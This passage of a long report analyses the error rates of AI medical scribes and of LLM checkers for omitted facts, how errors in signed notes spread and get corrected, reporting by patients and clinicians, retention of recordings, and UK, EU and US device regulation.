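| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single-call version catches more and costs about a tenth as much, but a clinician who sees its flag knows only to reread the note, whereas the multi-step version also gives them something specific to look for. The multi-step version's severity grades may be too high. When Fox, a physician, graded ten of the facts it had flagged as "critical", without seeing its grades, he rated only one as critical. On a second look he raised that to six, and he considered all ten clinically material.

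Both versions almost always miss a fact left out of one section if it appears elsewhere in the note. If a note leaves kidney tenderness out of the examination but mentions it in the assessment, the check for that fact will probably pass. The multi-step version caught none of 57 such notes, and the single-call version caught four. These omissions lose less information, because a careful reader could still find the fact in the note.

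One objection is that the multi-step version closely resembles the procedure that built the test. Both start by listing facts from a transcript, so the method may do well partly because it applies the same standard for a complete note. Fox and colleagues reply that a separate fact-checking procedure, with different prompts and another model listing the facts, scored about as well on paired discrimination. Fox also judged ten notes on which the multi-step version and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the multi-step version every time. His judgments are weaker evidence because he designed the method.

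The multi-step version is also poor at finding added or altered content, because it looks for missing facts and an invented symptom doesn't remove any. A hospital that used it would need a second judge to catch these errors.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an omission, roughly the share in the census. For the multi-step version:

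True flags: 150 × 0.246 ≈ 37

False flags: 850 × 0.027 ≈ 23

| | Multi-step | Single-call |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 37 | 55 |
| False flags | 23 | 53 |
| Omission notes missed | 113 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are true | 62% | 51% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12% | 11% |
| Cost | $450 | $46 |

Flags from either version are worth following up, since at least half are true. But an unflagged note is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. About 15% of unchecked notes would have an omission, compared with 11% or 12% of unflagged notes. A clinician who reviewed only the flagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

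The numbers of false flags are also uncertain, because the benchmark had only 112 clean notes. The 95% confidence intervals are 8 to 65 for the multi-step version and 26 to 105 for the single-call version.

### What happened with vendors' notes

These rates did not carry over when Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 notes from the commercial products. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no error in the other 174.

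| | Multi-step | Single-call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Notes with no confirmed error flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |
| True flags per 1,000 notes | 78 | 128 |
| False flags per 1,000 notes | 190 | 376 |

With the same 150 omissions per 1,000 notes, the single-call version would flag about half of the notes. Both detection and false alarms rose because real notes leave out more than one fact. The multi-step version marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per vendor note, compared with 1.1 per constructed note. Some of the false flags may be real gaps, since the census used a strict standard and a note with no omissions by that standard could still lack something useful.

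A lower threshold makes the single-call version usable again. If it flags only notes that score below 8, it catches 32.2% of notes with a confirmed omission and flags 5.2% of the others. Fox and colleagues chose this threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it would probably perform somewhat worse in a hospital. A hospital would also need to set a separate threshold for each scribe, because the false-alarm rate at the original setting ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

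The multi-step check still had one advantage, which was that its flags often named the missing fact. It flagged 45 notes with an omission that the census had confirmed, and in 34 of them an automatic word comparison matched the fact it named to that omission.

### Disagreement about what is complete

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins found a similar weakness in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, which used three models to judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge rates a complete answer above an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so using the judges would have saved them almost no work.

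More detailed prompts with examples had the same effect that Fox and colleagues saw. In one set-up, they led GPT-5 Mini to flag more answers without getting better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. Its detection of incomplete answers rose from 68% to 84%, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about dropping weights on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Measuring only agreement on the verdict can therefore overstate how well a judge performs. The study covers advice to patients, which could include an almost endless list of useful points, so a judge that can refer to a transcript has an easier task.

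A checker could learn what matters from clinicians' past decisions instead of relying on a model's judgment. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a small model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records a clinician would include in the summary. For a new admission, the software picks the 100 most likely sentences, and an LLM judge checks only whether the AI-written summary covers them.

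Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 admissions. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance. The method cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. A model trained this way will also learn clinicians' bad habits. For example, if they routinely left out smoking history, it would treat smoking history as unimportant. Nobody appears to have tried the method on notes from recorded consultations.

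### Flags with a set miss rate

All these checkers need a threshold, and most developers choose one that seems to work. CARE, the system by Bedi and colleagues that marks possible errors in summaries, instead bases its threshold on a target for missed errors. A strong model first labels the true omissions in a sample of documents. A cheaper model then scores every source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out. CARE chooses the cut-offs for the two scores together so that, with 95% confidence, it misses on average no more than a chosen share of each document's omissions. Bedi and colleagues mostly set this share at 15%.

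The procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents, because with only 18, a system with a true miss rate of 15% would have a more than 5% chance of missing none (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.054).

In notes from simulated consultations, CARE found 89% of the omissions by marking about 15 of the 52 source sentences. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it had to mark 236 of 359 sentences to find 91%, which saves little effort because a clinician still has to read two thirds of the source. CARE's target limits the number of missed errors, so when the judge is poor at identifying omissions, CARE has to mark more text to meet it.

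Whether CARE meets the 15% limit on missed omissions also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. Two clinicians relabelled a small sample of consultation notes, and CARE had missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one and 21.0% according to the other.

In the trial with three clinicians, either the reviewer or CARE identified 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for reviewers working without CARE. However, an automated check of the edited summaries found similar improvements in both groups. CARE's flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no good evidence that they made the finished summaries more complete.

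### Restoring facts and linking them to the transcript

Links such as Abridge's connect a sentence in the note to the part of the transcript it is based on, so they can't point to a fact that the note leaves out. A checker can show the part of the transcript that the note fails to cover, as the multi-step version does with its quotations.

Hossain and colleagues used a model to add facts missing from draft notes. Their software turns the transcript into a knowledge graph, a structured list of medical concepts and the relations between them. It then checks the draft note for the concepts but not the relations. For each concept it can't find, it sends the model the concept's name and up to two supporting lines of dialogue, with instructions to add a short sentence citing those lines.

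In every test, the revised notes recovered more of what clinicians had written. In 45 rehabilitation sessions, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points, or about one recovered fact per note. But across three models, the revisions also added about 35 statements per note, and a judge could not trace a quarter of them to the transcript. The judge may be wrong about some of these, but if even half are fabrications, the revision adds about four false statements for every fact it recovers.

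For now, showing a clinician the suspected omissions seems safer than inserting them automatically. The citations would help the clinician check them, but Hossain and colleagues removed the citations before scoring and did not test whether they pointed to the right lines.

### Asking the clinician and reading the record

Some missing facts are not in the transcript at all. Amazon researchers audited notes that a language model had drafted from 3,000 real primary care visits, using the notes in the patients' records as the reference. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, report these causes:

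| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's existing record | 32.9% |
| It was a physical finding that nobody said aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speaker only implied it | 11.2% |
| The speaker used a lay term where the record is specific | 2.6% |
| Speech recognition garbled it | 0.8% |
| Other | 5.6% |

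A model assigned these causes, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a checker that compares the note only with the transcript would miss most of these gaps. A clinician could supply about 47% of the missing facts, including the unspoken findings, in a few words each.

Cohen and colleagues built a system that drafts a note, asks the clinician a question of up to 20 words, and updates the draft from an answer of up to five words. In their tests, a model with access to the correct note answered in place of the clinician. On the real visits, asking five questions raised the share of reference facts in the note from 46.9% to 48.8%, a small part of the gain the audit suggested was possible. Simple questions produced nearly all the benefit.

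When the researchers removed parts of the conversation from the transcripts, asking five questions raised the match score for drafted orders from 51.7 to 65.9. With the original transcripts, the score fell slightly, from 70.5 to 69.1. About 9% of questions about notes and billing codes made the result worse, often because the system asked about something already settled and then rewrote correct text. A clinician would also have to spend time on every question, including the unhelpful ones.

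A system could find up to a third of the missing facts in the patient's existing record, without asking a question. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview and observation study, some participants suggested that a scribe could use the patient's history to propose topics during the visit. It might prompt the doctor to ask Ruth whether she still takes amlodipine. This would be safer than copying the drug into the note afterwards, because she could say that she had stopped.

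If an AI scribe uses the patient's record, the system that checks its notes needs access to the record too. Otherwise, the checker will flag a correct dose from the record as fabricated because nobody said it aloud. But a checker that accepts anything in the record will also pass an outdated dose that the patient corrected during the visit.

### When the writer and the checker miss the same things

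A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the scribe. If both use the same model, the judge may rate a fact as unimportant for the same reason the scribe did. Cohen and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the notes, ask and answer the questions, and grade the results. They acknowledge that this may have inflated their scores.

CARE's labels and its judge both come from GPT-5 models, so the two may share errors. To test the effect of this, Bedi and colleagues added labelling errors that matched the judge's mistakes. The share of documents with an unmarked fabrication rose above the 15% limit on three sets of documents, reaching 27% for the discharge summaries.

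Using another company's model may reduce this risk but won't remove it. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with a Gemini model. Gemini did better on single notes, where one design caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it was also allowed more reasoning. It was still much worse at finding omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96).

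Clinicians seem to complement a checker well. In the CARE trial, the software's marks alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found about half of the rest. Clinicians found about the same share without any marks, so the omissions that the software missed don't seem to have been harder for them to find. This evidence is encouraging but not firm, because it comes from only three clinicians.

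A model that checks a note against the transcript cannot detect some errors in the transcript itself. If speech recognition drops a patient's "uh-uh" in reply to a question about fever, neither the AI scribe nor the checking model receives her answer, and a list of facts drawn from the transcript will also omit it. If the software attributes her husband's penicillin allergy to her, the checking model will find a line that supports the false statement and pass it. A second program working from the audio might catch such errors. Otherwise, the people who were in the room have to catch them.

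## After signature: how errors spread, are reported and are corrected

If neither the clinician nor a checking program catches an error, sign-off makes it part of the patient's record. Suppose Ruth's doctor signs a note that lists her husband's penicillin allergy as hers. When Ruth comes back with the rash, the doctor copies her history from the old note into the new one. A nurse adds the allergy to the list that the prescribing software checks, and a referral letter to a skin specialist includes it. Billing software reads the note and puts a code for penicillin allergy on the claim to her insurer. A year later, an AI program summarises her record for a new doctor and finds the allergy in several places.

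### How copies make an error look confirmed

Sorin and Klang (2026) describe most of these routes in a short commentary, *AI Scribe Safety*. Copy and paste was spreading errors through record systems long before AI scribes, which add another way for errors to get in. A wrong dose in one note can reappear in the next medication list. If a note leaves out that a patient was short of breath, documents based on it will probably leave it out too. If a note gives a plan without the reasons, a later clinician may keep following the plan without knowing why.

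Doctors often check a fact by looking for it elsewhere in the record. In Ruth's case that would mislead them, because every mention of the allergy goes back to one sentence her husband spoke. Lee calls this "laundered history", in which the next AI summary is based on the earlier notes and presents the error as established (*AI in Clinical Practice*, slides from a workshop at the US National Academies, April 2026).

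Nobody seems to have measured how often scribe errors spread like this. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and AI summaries. They also want researchers to record whether anyone corrected the errors and whether the errors affected care.

The best-documented case of spread involves a different kind of software, which summarises incoming letters for GP practices. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool, that falsely recorded type 2 diabetes and probable angina and listed drugs with doses. The summary didn't mention that he had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time. It named the source of the letter as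 "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

According to a doctor speaking for the health service, a staff member had noticed the mistake and was correcting the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. That entry presumably led to the invitation. A nurse questioned the diagnosis when the man came in for a routine blood test the next day, and the two of them found the summary in his notes.

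### Correcting the copies

If Ruth notices her mistaken allergy, her doctor can attach a correction to the first note. That may leave every copy as it was:

| Copy | Why it may stay wrong |
|---|---|
| The next visit's note | Copied text usually has no link to the original |
| The allergy list | It is a separate field that somebody has to edit |
| The referral letter | The specialist's clinic keeps its own copy |
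| The billing code | The claim has already gone to the insurer |
| The AI summary | The program may read the old notes along with the correction |

To correct every copy, the doctor would need to know where the text had gone. A record system could help by tagging copied text with its source, but it could not change copies held by other organisations. If the doctor corrects only the notes, the prescribing software will keep warning against penicillin.

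AI summaries are a newer problem, because a program that reads Ruth's whole record will find several documents that mention the allergy and only one that withdraws it. A careful reader would follow the correction, however many documents repeat the error. A summariser may do the same, but a hospital should test this with planted corrections before relying on its summaries.

### Audits and edit rates

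Hospitals can find errors in several ways, but each misses many. Only an audit of randomly chosen notes can give an error rate, because it doesn't depend on someone complaining. An audit can also find omissions if the reviewers have the transcript or, as in Taylor's pilot, were at the visit. But a small sample will probably miss rare errors, as it would with Utah's renewals.

An audit of drafts counts errors before the clinician has corrected them, while an audit of signed notes counts those that remain. Neither shows where an error spread unless the auditors reopen the record months later.

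Comparing drafts with signed notes is cheaper and can cover every visit. Abridge told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model (*Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*). At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a monitoring team led by the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany tracks how much clinicians edit the "history" and "assessment and plan" sections over time, according to her slides from the National Academies workshop.

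A trend in edits is hard to interpret, though. Suppose clinicians corrected 16 errors per 100 notes in January and 8 in June. Two very different explanations fit:

| | Errors per 100 drafts | Share corrected | Corrections | Errors left after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 50% | 16 | 16 |
| June, if the scribe improved | 16 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| June, if clinicians checked less | 32 | 25% | 8 | 24 |

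The hospital would see the same fall in corrections whether the number of errors in signed notes had halved or risen by half. A small audit in both months would show which had happened. Corrections that clinicians add after signing would also be useful to track, since they show errors that got past sign-off, although only the ones somebody later noticed.

### What clinicians report

Many scribes let clinicians comment on a draft in the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed such comments from UCSF, where 470 physicians used Abridge in 50,123 outpatient visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians left 467 comments, or fewer than one per hundred visits.

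The researchers grouped the comments in two steps. They used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program to put similar comments together. The first run left 148 comments in no group. The researchers read through the groups, removed the ones that were mostly praise, fragments or otherwise unrelated to safety, and clustered the remaining 390 comments again. This gave clearer groups:

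| Subject of the comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% |
| Details specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Discussions recorded incompletely | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or histories given to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| History together with assessment and plan | 28 | 7.2% |

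The medication comments describe misspelled drug names, wrong doses and incomplete instructions, such as those for tapering a drug. Other physicians complained that the scribe left out the risks and benefits they had discussed before an operation.

The 18.5% is a share of the comments that passed a coarse filter, which counted missing phone numbers for sleep centres and complaints about formatting as safety-related. It does not measure how often notes contain medication errors. The 72 reports from 50,123 visits amount to about one per 700 visits, but this leaves out errors that doctors missed or corrected without commenting. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented. If 32% of UCSF's drafts had problems, as in Taylor's pilot, about 16,000 drafts would have had at least one, and the 390 comments would cover roughly one in 40 of those drafts.

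A few people also shaped the results. One physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and the sleep medicine group seems to come largely from a single specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. When Dai and colleagues limited each physician to ten comments and grouped them again, 21 of the remaining 101 were about medication, so the prominence of that subject doesn't depend on one physician. They present the results as signals that problems exist, without determining how large the risk is. UCSF is now building language models to pick out the critical safety events from this feedback.

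Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, collected far more comments than UCSF in a shorter time. Greene describes its ten-week pilot in early 2024, which covered more than 1,000 physicians and 63,000 visits, in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article published by Kaiser's own medical groups. Two staff members read more than 3,600 comments, about six for every hundred visits, compared with fewer than one at UCSF. The pilot's physicians had signed up as testers and Kaiser was actively asking for their views, so the higher rate is no reason to think that its scribe was worse.

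Physicians in the pilot also rated 14% of the visits. Of those ratings, 78% were four or five stars and 7% were one or two. The ratings reflect physicians' impressions of the drafts, so a note with an error the physician hasn't noticed may still get five stars.

Paul Boyer, a Kaiser psychotherapist in Oakland, California, told KFF Health News that he and his colleagues end up correcting Abridge's notes, and that the software is poor at picking up emotional tone. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. Most error counts would miss this problem, because a note can match the transcript exactly and still leave out the pressured speech that points to mania. A Kaiser spokesperson said that clinicians don't have to use AI.

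Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in Oakland and a union representative, chooses not to use Abridge. She told American Community Media, in an article LAist republished as *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, that managers often recommend it to staff who face discipline for late notes. She objects mainly to the recording of therapy and the pressure on staff, so her objections are not evidence about accuracy. But the same article describes a supervisor in Southern California telling a worker who raised concerns that it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI. Staff who expect that response are less likely to report errors, and an organisation could then wrongly take the lack of reports to mean that they are satisfied.

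### Incident reports

Hospitals and practices also have formal systems for staff to report events that harmed a patient or could have. A scribe error appears there only if someone recognises it, connects it with the software and takes the time to file a report. The last clinician to see the error may work somewhere else and not know that an AI wrote the note.

Counts of AI incidents also depend on how people classify each event. The doctor who spoke for the health service about the false diabetes diagnosis called it a "one-off case of human error". The member of staff did save the wrong version, but software had generated the false diagnosis. A count that followed his description would leave this case out. Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces inaccurate summaries.

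A public database can err in the other direction and overstate harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that relies partly on software to write entries from news reports. Its entry *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* classes the Oakland clinicians' complaints as an "AI incident" and lists the type of harm as physical injury. However, the entry's explanation mentions only the time clinicians spent on corrections and the possibility of harm to patients. An injury count based on such entries would include at least one injury that nobody has reported.

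### What patients find

Patients are better placed than any other later reader to spot errors in a note, because they were at the appointment. Many can now read their notes online. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began researching AI scribes after patients told local branches that the tools were causing errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on 44 stories from the public and a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults.

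In the most serious case, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". The test had found no demyelination, which is damage to the covering of the nerves that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but the patient was told they had it. In another case collected by Healthwatch, a scribe replaced a drug with one of a similar name. A different patient's summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and a third summary wrongly recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

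The Next Web argues that such cases leave the final check to the person least equipped to make it. That is true for a technical test result, but less so for the other cases. A patient can know without medical training that nobody mentioned Prozac, and may remember an instruction about a migraine prescription better than a doctor who has since seen twenty other patients. Some patients can't make these checks, including those who don't read their notes or are too ill to. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the notes didn't match what they had meant to say, and that their GPs were unaware of their communication needs.

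Neither the stories nor the poll gives an error rate, because people with a bad experience had more reason to send in a story and the poll was about attitudes. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used, either because there wasn't one or because nobody told them. A patient who doesn't know about the scribe can still report a wrong diagnosis, but won't report it as an AI error.

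Patients also found errors before scribes became common. In an earlier Healthwatch survey, described by Pharmacy Business, 23% of adults had noticed mistakes or gaps in their records, and 16% of those who reported inaccuracies said information about their medication was wrong. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make summaries more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

In the poll, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% were for mental health problems and 23% for domestic abuse. Healthwatch England suggests that some patients may avoid a sensitive subject rather than ask the clinician to turn the scribe off. The note would then match the conversation but lack what the patient had come to say, and no check of the finished note could find the gap.

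Healthwatch recommends that services tell patients whom to contact about errors, and that regulators make clear which body should handle problems the service doesn't resolve. Sixty-nine per cent of people said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if clinicians committed to checking the accuracy of what the scribe wrote.

### Documented error and documented harm

There appears to be no public report of a confirmed physical injury caused by an ambient scribe's error. The documented consequences are milder. A healthcare professional who found a misdiagnosis in their own AI-written summary told Healthwatch it was a "very traumatising experience". The false diabetes diagnosis, which came from another type of software, led to an unnecessary invitation. Older dictation software has contributed to more serious consequences, including the unnecessary procedure after "normal vascular flow"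 became "no vascular flow".

Yazdany described another case, in which a patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient agreed to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". If a colleague had relied on that note and renewed the drug, the patient could have been harmed, though Yazdany's slides don't report any injury.

Few people have looked for injuries caused by scribes, so the lack of confirmed cases does not show that scribes are safe. A scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* examined 52 studies of ambient scribes published between 2023 and 2026, of which only four were randomised trials. Yesil (2026) summarises the review in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*: clinicians were consistently satisfied, but formal accuracy audits were rare, and hardly any study in routine care tracked errors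 systematically or graded their harm. Researchers who did audit the notes found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem.

Yesil concludes that health systems are "ignoring basic patient safety". A review of published studies can't show that, since hospitals may run audits they don't publish. It does show that the public evidence covers satisfaction much better than accuracy, and satisfaction can't be used as a measure of accuracy. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both scribes in a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

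Kaiser's pilot shows how easily a study can miss harm. One of its leaders said that they had found "no evidence of harm", but the pilot relied on physicians' ratings, comments and questionnaires over ten weeks. If a symptom missing from a note delayed a diagnosis, the consequences could appear a year later in another clinic, in a patient who was already ill, and nobody there would have a reason to blame the scribe. To detect such harm, researchers would have to follow a large sample of visits for months and compare them with visits documented in the usual way.

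The review team also wrote a checklist, REDI-ADS, for future studies and purchases of AI scribes. Its first tier covers technical testing and a defined list of error types before the scribe goes into use. Under the second tier, health systems should show that the scribe fits safely into clinical work and keep monitoring safety over the long term.

### What an investigator would need

Suppose a hospital wants to find out how "null demyelination" became demyelination, and that the doctor had read the test result aloud. Each piece of evidence would answer a different question:

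| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Audio | Whether the doctor said "null" |
| Transcript | Whether speech recognition lost the word |
| Draft note | Whether the language model left it out |
| Edit history | Whether the clinician changed the sentence before signing |
| Software version and settings | Which other notes might have the same fault |

If the hospital had only the signed note, it could see that the diagnosis was wrong by comparing the note with the laboratory's report, but it couldn't tell whether to complain to the supplier, move the microphone or talk to the doctor. It would have no laboratory report for checking something the patient said, such as an answer about fever.

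Clinicians' memory is an unreliable check on a signed note. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles found accounts of clinicians who didn't recognise their own AI-written notes or remember the patient at the next visit, the university reports in *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

The recording has often been deleted before anyone needs it. EverHealth, a US vendor, deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. UCLA Health keeps its recordings for 14 days and Microsoft stores Dragon Copilot's for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. A Kaiser spokesperson also gives a limit of 14 days in the article republished by LAist. By contrast, Commure's *Data Retention Policy* sets a period of six years for audio, transcripts and notes. Athelas' *Scribe Retention Policy* lets each site choose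 a period of one day or more, after which nobody can recover the data. If a site doesn't choose a period, Athelas keeps all the data.

With a 14-day limit, Ruth's recording would have been deleted before she came back with the rash and could mention that she has no allergy. She probably couldn't have used it herself. UCSF Health, for example, doesn't give patients copies because it doesn't treat the recording as part of the official record, and it generally doesn't allow them to make their own.

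One good reason to delete a recording is that it contains everything said in the room, including things that neither patient nor clinician wanted in the record. One patient quoted in the article that LAist republished feared that intimate conversations could reach employers or family. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England's guidance says that organisations should typically delete audio and transcripts once they have a verified summary, unless they can justify keeping them, for instance to monitor the tool's performance. But "verified" usually means that a clinician has signed the note, so if the clinician missed an error, deleting the audio and transcript removes the evidence of it.

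Hospitals have legal as well as privacy reasons to delete transcripts. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog's account of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most or perhaps all US institutions delete them once the note is final, chiefly because lawyers could demand them in a malpractice case. Hospitals don't publish these policies, so the estimate rests on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks. In *Always On*, the malpractice insurer ProAssurance warns doctors of the same legal risk and advises them to explain the deletion policy on the consent form. But a recording can also protect a doctor, for example by proving that they gave a warning the scribe left out.

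Hospitals could keep a random sample of recordings for audits, with patients' consent, and hold the rest long enough for patients to read their notes and object. If a patient complained, the hospital would not delete that recording. The draft, the edit history and the version number are less intrusive than audio, so a hospital could keep them for longer. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends storing the system's logs apart from the medical record, which would keep the patient's file readable. An investigator could tell from the draft whether it contained the word "null", but if it didn't, they would still need the audio or transcript to find out why.

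## Regulation and legal responsibility

A regulator's powers over a scribe that writes wrong notes depend largely on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. Device makers have to meet safety requirements before selling the product, then watch for problems and report serious incidents, while makers of ordinary office software have no such duties. A scribe usually counts as a device only if it informs diagnosis or treatment, rather than just recording and summarising what people said.

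### The purpose test

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, applied this test to scribes on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The guidance covers Great Britain and includes nine worked examples. The test depends on the product's intended purpose, as shown by the maker's instructions, labels and advertising, not on the technology inside it.

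Software that only transcribes Ruth's first visit would not be a medical device. Neither would software that summarises the visit, as long as a clinician reviews the summary and the maker doesn't intend the software to add suggestions. Software that suggested a kidney infection as a possible cause of Ruth's symptoms would be a device. In one MHRA example, a summarising tool has an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses, with an on-screen warning that it doesn't replace traditional methods. The MHRA still treats the product as a device, because a disclaimer can't override a medical purpose that is clear from the product and its sales material.

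A drafted prescription with an inferred dose falls between two of the examples. In one, software that puts information from the consultation into medication lists or order sets for a clinician to confirm is not a medical device, provided the maker doesn't intend it to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect the clinician's decision. In the other, software works out which tests a patient needs, orders them without anyone's approval, and is therefore a device.

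If Ruth's doctor says "hydroxyzine, 25 milligrams at bedtime" and the software copies those words into the right fields, the first example fits. If the doctor says only "hydroxyzine" and the software adds "three times a day", the frequency is new information about treatment, so the product is probably a device. A supplier could reasonably reply that software filling in a fixed preference that the doctor has saved is only retrieving it, much as a letter-drafting tool retrieves facts from the record. That reply is weaker if the software uses the patient's history to propose a dose.

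Advertising alone can determine whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions and counts one as a device only because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A company could therefore take a product out of device regulation by changing its advertising.

Some AI scribes add diagnoses that the clinician never made, but this error doesn't make them medical devices, because under the guidance an unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose. The MHRA expects makers to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design before they resort to warnings, but device law gives it no way to enforce this on a product that isn't a device.

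Medical device status does not always bring outside scrutiny. In Great Britain, the maker of a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, declares for itself that the product meets the rules. An independent body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. Software falls into Class IIa if it makes a diagnosis or supplies decisive information for one, such as a probability of disease that doctors will rely on. Most other software is Class I, so a product that proposes doses but not diagnoses might need no outside assessment.

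The European Union is stricter on this point. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so a scribe that proposes doses could need independent certification there but not in Great Britain. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration draws much the same line as the MHRA. It treats a scribe as a medical device if the software proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention, but not if it only turns speech into a record.

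### The American exclusions

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for administrative support. The administrative support exclusion, as the FDA quotes it in *Is the Software Function Intended For Administrative Support*, lists billing, appointment schedules and similar tasks, but not clinical notes.

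Another exclusion covers software intended to transfer, store, convert or display patient records equivalent to a paper chart, according to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?* Under the statute, the exclusion applies only if health professionals create or review the records, the software is part of a certified record system, and its purpose does not include analysing records for diagnosis or treatment.

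A transcript fits this exclusion fairly well, but a summary fits less well because the scribe writes new text instead of storing or reformatting old text. Software is a device only if it has a medical purpose, though, so a supplier can argue that a tool for drafting notes has no such purpose and doesn't need the exclusion.

*Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?* explains that the US health secretary can undo the records exclusion for a software function after public notice and comment, if the secretary finds that the function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". That finding would be hard to make without a confirmed injury from an AI scribe.

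A third exclusion covers some software that gives clinicians advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or body sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
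- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as cutting unnecessary regulation. But the law firm Covington argues in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept many existing policies and that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

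Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a single specific answer, instead of options to consider, fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A scribe that suggested nitrofurantoin for Ruth could fall under this policy. In Great Britain, the same suggestion would make the scribe a medical device.

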